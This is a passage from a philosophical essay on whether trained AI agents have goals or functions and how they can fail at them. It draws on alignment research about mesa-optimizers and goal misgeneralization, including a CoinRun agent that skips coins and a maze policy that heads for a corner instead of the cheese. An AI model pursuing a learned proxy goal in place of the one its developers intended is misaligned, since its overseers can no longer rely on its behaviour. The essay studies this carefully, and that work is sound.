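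When training produces a network that does this, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The base objective is the one the training algorithm used to choose between networks. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, an agent that learned to look for red things would navigate competently to the red objects.

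*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses a notion of purpose close to that of a selected function, and it anticipated much of the gap reading. It notes that a network's actions no longer depend on the base objective once training is over. According to the paper, a mesa-optimizer should keep pursuing its mesa-objective after a shift, because it uses that objective to choose its actions.

On this account, an agent can still err in many ways. It could look for a door and misjudge the route, or it could find the red object it was looking for and so fail at its purpose. Reading the mesa-objective directly from the network, if we could do it, would also be very useful for predicting what the agent will do.

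However, it may not apply to the CoinRun agent. The agent could get through its levels with a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles, and nothing in the CoinRun experiments indicates that it compares plans. If it doesn't compare plans, then like the bottle cap, it has a purpose but no goal. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

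### Inside the maze-solving mouse

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside a network without requiring that the network perform search. They studied one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

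Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the routes to the two separated at some "decision square". Guessing that the mouse would always reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. They then fitted a simple statistical model using the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. In mazes not used for fitting, the model was right 82.4% of the time, which removes a little over a third of the errors.

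The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after controlling for the number of steps. This would be odd if the mouse planned its route, because nearby cheese behind a long wall takes many steps to reach. It suggests that seeing cheese nearby attracts the mouse.

The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers found eleven channels whose activity followed the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's choices, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's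 location.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network. When they set a number in one cheese-tracking channel to a large positive value, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But the mouse was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels. The network probably has other ways of following cheese that they didn't find.

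The channels might only carry information about where the cheese is, in which case changing them would redirect the mouse without changing its goal. Similarly, if someone turns a signpost to the railway station, travellers will walk the wrong way, although they still want to go to the station. To find the goal, researchers would also have to find what makes the mouse choose between the cheese and the corner.

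*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up study of the same network, comes closer to this. Many channels in the network's last convolutional layer have a simple interpretation, such as "go up" or "go left". Following these channels leads to the cheese when it is in the region used for training, but often leads to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. This narrows down where in the network the failure occurs but doesn't fully explain why.

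Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. This describes its behaviour better than a single behavioral objective does. But if going to the corner is one of its goals, the mouse isn't making a mistake when it goes there. Its training history provides a standard for calling this a mistake, because the reward came from the cheese, which often wasn't in the very corner.

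### Skill, distraction and preference

An agent can also miss its target because it lacks the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate this from a lack of goal-directedness by comparing a model's performance on block-building tasks with the best performance its abilities would allow. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does the best it can with poor measurements.

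A score below zero means that a model does worse than chance. The agent that followed the anti-expert bot would presumably get such a score, because it collected more penalties than an agent moving at random. This seems better than rating reliable failure and reliable success as equally goal-directed. But a low score only indicates that the agent isn't fully pursuing the task someone chose to measure. We would have to find out separately that it was following the bot.

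In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and examined its internals. They had the model move step by step through mazes written as text. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance, whereas a reflected level would presumably defeat an agent that only runs right.

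The model was more easily distracted by keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. This resembles the collecting of surplus keys in Keys and Chests, but the effect is modest, since 97% of the model's moves were optimal in the maze with a key and no door.

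Arghal and colleagues also recovered a coarse map of the maze from the model's internal activity, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks aimless in the real maze may therefore make sense on the model's less accurate map, and this would be hard to discover from behaviour alone.

The best evidence that an agent's present goals can predict its choices after a shift comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, one object per maze. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, including some with colours and shapes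 the agent had never encountered.

They gave each object a score for each agent, and predicted that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)$$

where σ is the S-shaped formula used earlier for the agent at the fork. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. These predictions were right 89.7% of the time. Training hadn't required the agents to have such consistent preferences, since each training maze contained only one object.

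In these experiments, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines instead followed colour, preferring a yellow gem to a red line. Both teams used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, so anyone who used one experiment to predict which feature would matter more in the other would have been wrong.

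### Functions without a history

Some theories of function also look at the present or the future instead of the past. On Robert Cummins's theory, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. Much of what Mini and colleagues did fits this theory, since they picked a capacity, going to the cheese, and looked for the parts that contribute to it. In the CoinRun agent, we could look for the parts that contribute to moving right. This is a good way to predict the effects of changing those parts. But Cummins's theory gives no reason to analyse the capacity to get coins instead of the capacity to miss them, so it can't supply a standard by which the agent fails.

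John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait has a function if it gives its owner a propensity that would help the owner survive in its natural habitat, even if the trait has never helped anything survive before. A network doesn't need to survive, but we could replace survival with earning reward. Moving right then has a function if the agent's natural habitat is levels where the coin is at the end, but not if it is levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent can fail at its function outside its habitat. It is harder to see how it could keep the function if damage removed the propensity altogether, as when a diseased heart can no longer pump.

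In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) objects that all these theories, including the etiological one, depend on sorting traits into types. If my heart gets its function from what earlier hearts did, we already need to know what counts as a heart. The most plausible answer is that hearts are things with the function of pumping blood, but this makes the definition of function circular.

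A defender of etiological functions could repeat the answer to Davies that we can identify hearts by descent. The objection also has less force against trained functions, because the relevant history belongs to one network, which we can follow through training without knowing its function. But the objection still applies when we try to identify a disposition, because "go right" and "go right when the coin is at the end" are different classifications of the same past behaviour.

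Nanay defines functions by what would happen in other possible situations. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing F if its doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness in situations relatively close to the actual one. When a heart skips a beat, pumping would still have helped, so it still has the function of pumping. If wiggling your ears killed approaching predators, wiggling them would also contribute to your fitness, but such a situation is too remote to give your ears that function. Nanay says that how close a situation must be depends on what we are trying to explain.

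Suppose we again replace fitness with reward. When the CoinRun agent runs past a coin, it would have earned 10 points by touching it, and the situation need not have been very different for it to do so. So the agent has the function of touching the coin and fails to perform it. The accidental duplicate on the faulty disk has the same function, which avoids the strange result of denying it one. But an untrained network that stumbles about at the start of the level would also have earned 10 points by touching the coin, so it seems to have that function too. Nanay could reply that the untrained network's success is too remote to count. We would then need a principled way to decide which successes are close enough, and training history is an obvious candidate. In any case, knowing that an action would benefit an agent doesn't tell us whether the agent will take it.

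### Functions that come from users

In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a system's deployment function comes from what people want it to do. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text. A part of the system has a deployment function if it contributes to the function of the whole.

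It is less obvious that a network's parts can get functions from people who don't know what the parts do. According to the abstract, Hurshman (2024) argues that they can't, because the engineers of an opaque network lack the necessary beliefs about its mechanisms. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that resisted seawater, and the minerals contributed to that. This seems a good reply, since otherwise yeast couldn't have the function of making bread rise for a cook who knew no chemistry.

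Deployment functions allow for error, because a part that doesn't make its contribution is malfunctioning. The abstract acknowledges that etiological functions allow for error too, but argues against them on the grounds that people who study the insides of models want to predict and reduce failures in current use and have little interest in a model's history.

A defender of etiological functions could answer that history often explains a failure. Nobody wanted the mouse to go to the top right of a maze when the cheese was somewhere else. Whatever part of the network leads it there contributes to no deployment function, so deployment functions can't explain why the network contains that part. Its past effects can, because in training it led the mouse to the region where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues also relied on this history. Both the cheese and the top right had been associated with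 reward in training, so they tested which one the mouse would choose.

A model's deployment function can also change while the model stays the same. If a company withdraws a chatbot and then offers the same weights as a coding assistant, the function is new, but the model will answer any given question as before. Even the CoinRun agent's deployment function depends on whether we consider the task its researchers set it or their use of it as a demonstration.

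The etiological answer convincingly explains why a failure takes the form it does, if we have already seen the failure or examined the network. It is less convincing as a reason to judge a product by its trained function. If the chatbot gives bad medical advice, its users won't be reassured to learn that training never selected it for giving good advice.

### Comparing the accounts

The table takes CoinRun levels with misplaced coins as its test case.

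| Account | How does it describe the agent? | Does it leave room for error? | What does it help to predict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected function | It has the function of getting coins but doesn't perform it | Yes | Where failures are likely, but seldom what form they take |
| Intentional stance | Its goal is to move right, and it succeeds | Only if the agent pursues its best-fitting goal imperfectly | New choices, as long as the goal still fits |
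| Learned optimization | It fails at its purpose, and has a goal only if it searches | Yes, both for its purpose and for its own objective | Behaviour after a shift, if researchers can find the objective |
| Role function | Its parts contribute to moving right | Very little | The effects of changing its parts |
| Propensity | It depends which levels are its natural habitat | Yes when the habitat is wrong, but doubtful when the ability is gone | Little beyond the propensity we already know about |
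| Modal function | It fails to touch a coin that it could have benefited from | Yes | Very little |
| Deployment function | It depends what people want it for | Yes | Which failures its users will mind |

The accounts that best explain why a missed coin is a failure tend to predict poorly where the agent will go next. An agent can be wrong only by a standard that comes from something other than its disposition, such as its past or its users. But what it will do next depends on its disposition and its circumstances.

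### Can we combine a historical norm with a present forecast?

We can use a different account for each job. We can say both that training selected the agent for getting coins and that it will run past the next one. Hubinger and colleagues do this when they separate a system's purpose from its goal. We contradict ourselves only if we use the same word for both. For example, we might call the coin the agent's goal because of the agent's training history, as Butlin's account might suggest, and then expect the agent to pursue it.

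An agent's training history can still help predict its preferences. In the second half of their work, Brown and Young predicted agents' preferences from training alone, without fitting separate scores to each agent's choices. They assumed that each agent has a small set of values for features such as "red" or "cross", and that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. In their model, training on an object raises the values of its features until the agent pursues the object reliably.

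In an example with invented numbers, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, all features are equally easy to learn, and training on an object stops when its value reaches 4. An agent starts with every feature's value at zero and trains on red crosses, so "red" and "cross" both rise to 2. It then trains on red diamonds. A red diamond already has a value of 2 because it is red, so "red" and "diamond" each need to rise by only 1.

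| Feature | After training on red crosses | After further training on red diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1 |

The agent now gives a red diamond a value of 4 and a red cross a value of 5. By the preference formula, it should choose the red cross 73% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only diamonds. If the stages had come in the opposite order, it would prefer the diamond. Brown and Young found these effects in their real agents: values from the first stage persisted, a repeated feature gained value, and it limited how much value the new feature beside it gained.

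The full method allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature affecting the value of another. It uses 57 adjustable parameters shared across 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. The method fitted the agents' choices better than the alternatives tested, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference overall, so order seems to matter less across the agents than it does in this example.

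These forecasts needed data from other agents to show which features are easy to learn. They were also imperfect. Brown and Young use scores fitted directly to each agent's observed choices as a lower bound on the error. The experiments covered one kind of network in simple mazes, with at most two stages of training. It is unclear whether a sum of features could describe a language model's preferences.

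Even so, they show that a forecast can depend on more of an agent's history than the agent's function does. In the example, both stages of training contribute to the prediction that the agent will probably choose the red cross. It is harder to say whether this choice is a mistake, because no training maze contained both a red cross and a red diamond. Going to red crosses got its function in the first stage, and going to red diamonds got its function in the second. To call either choice wrong, the engineers will have to appeal to what they wanted.
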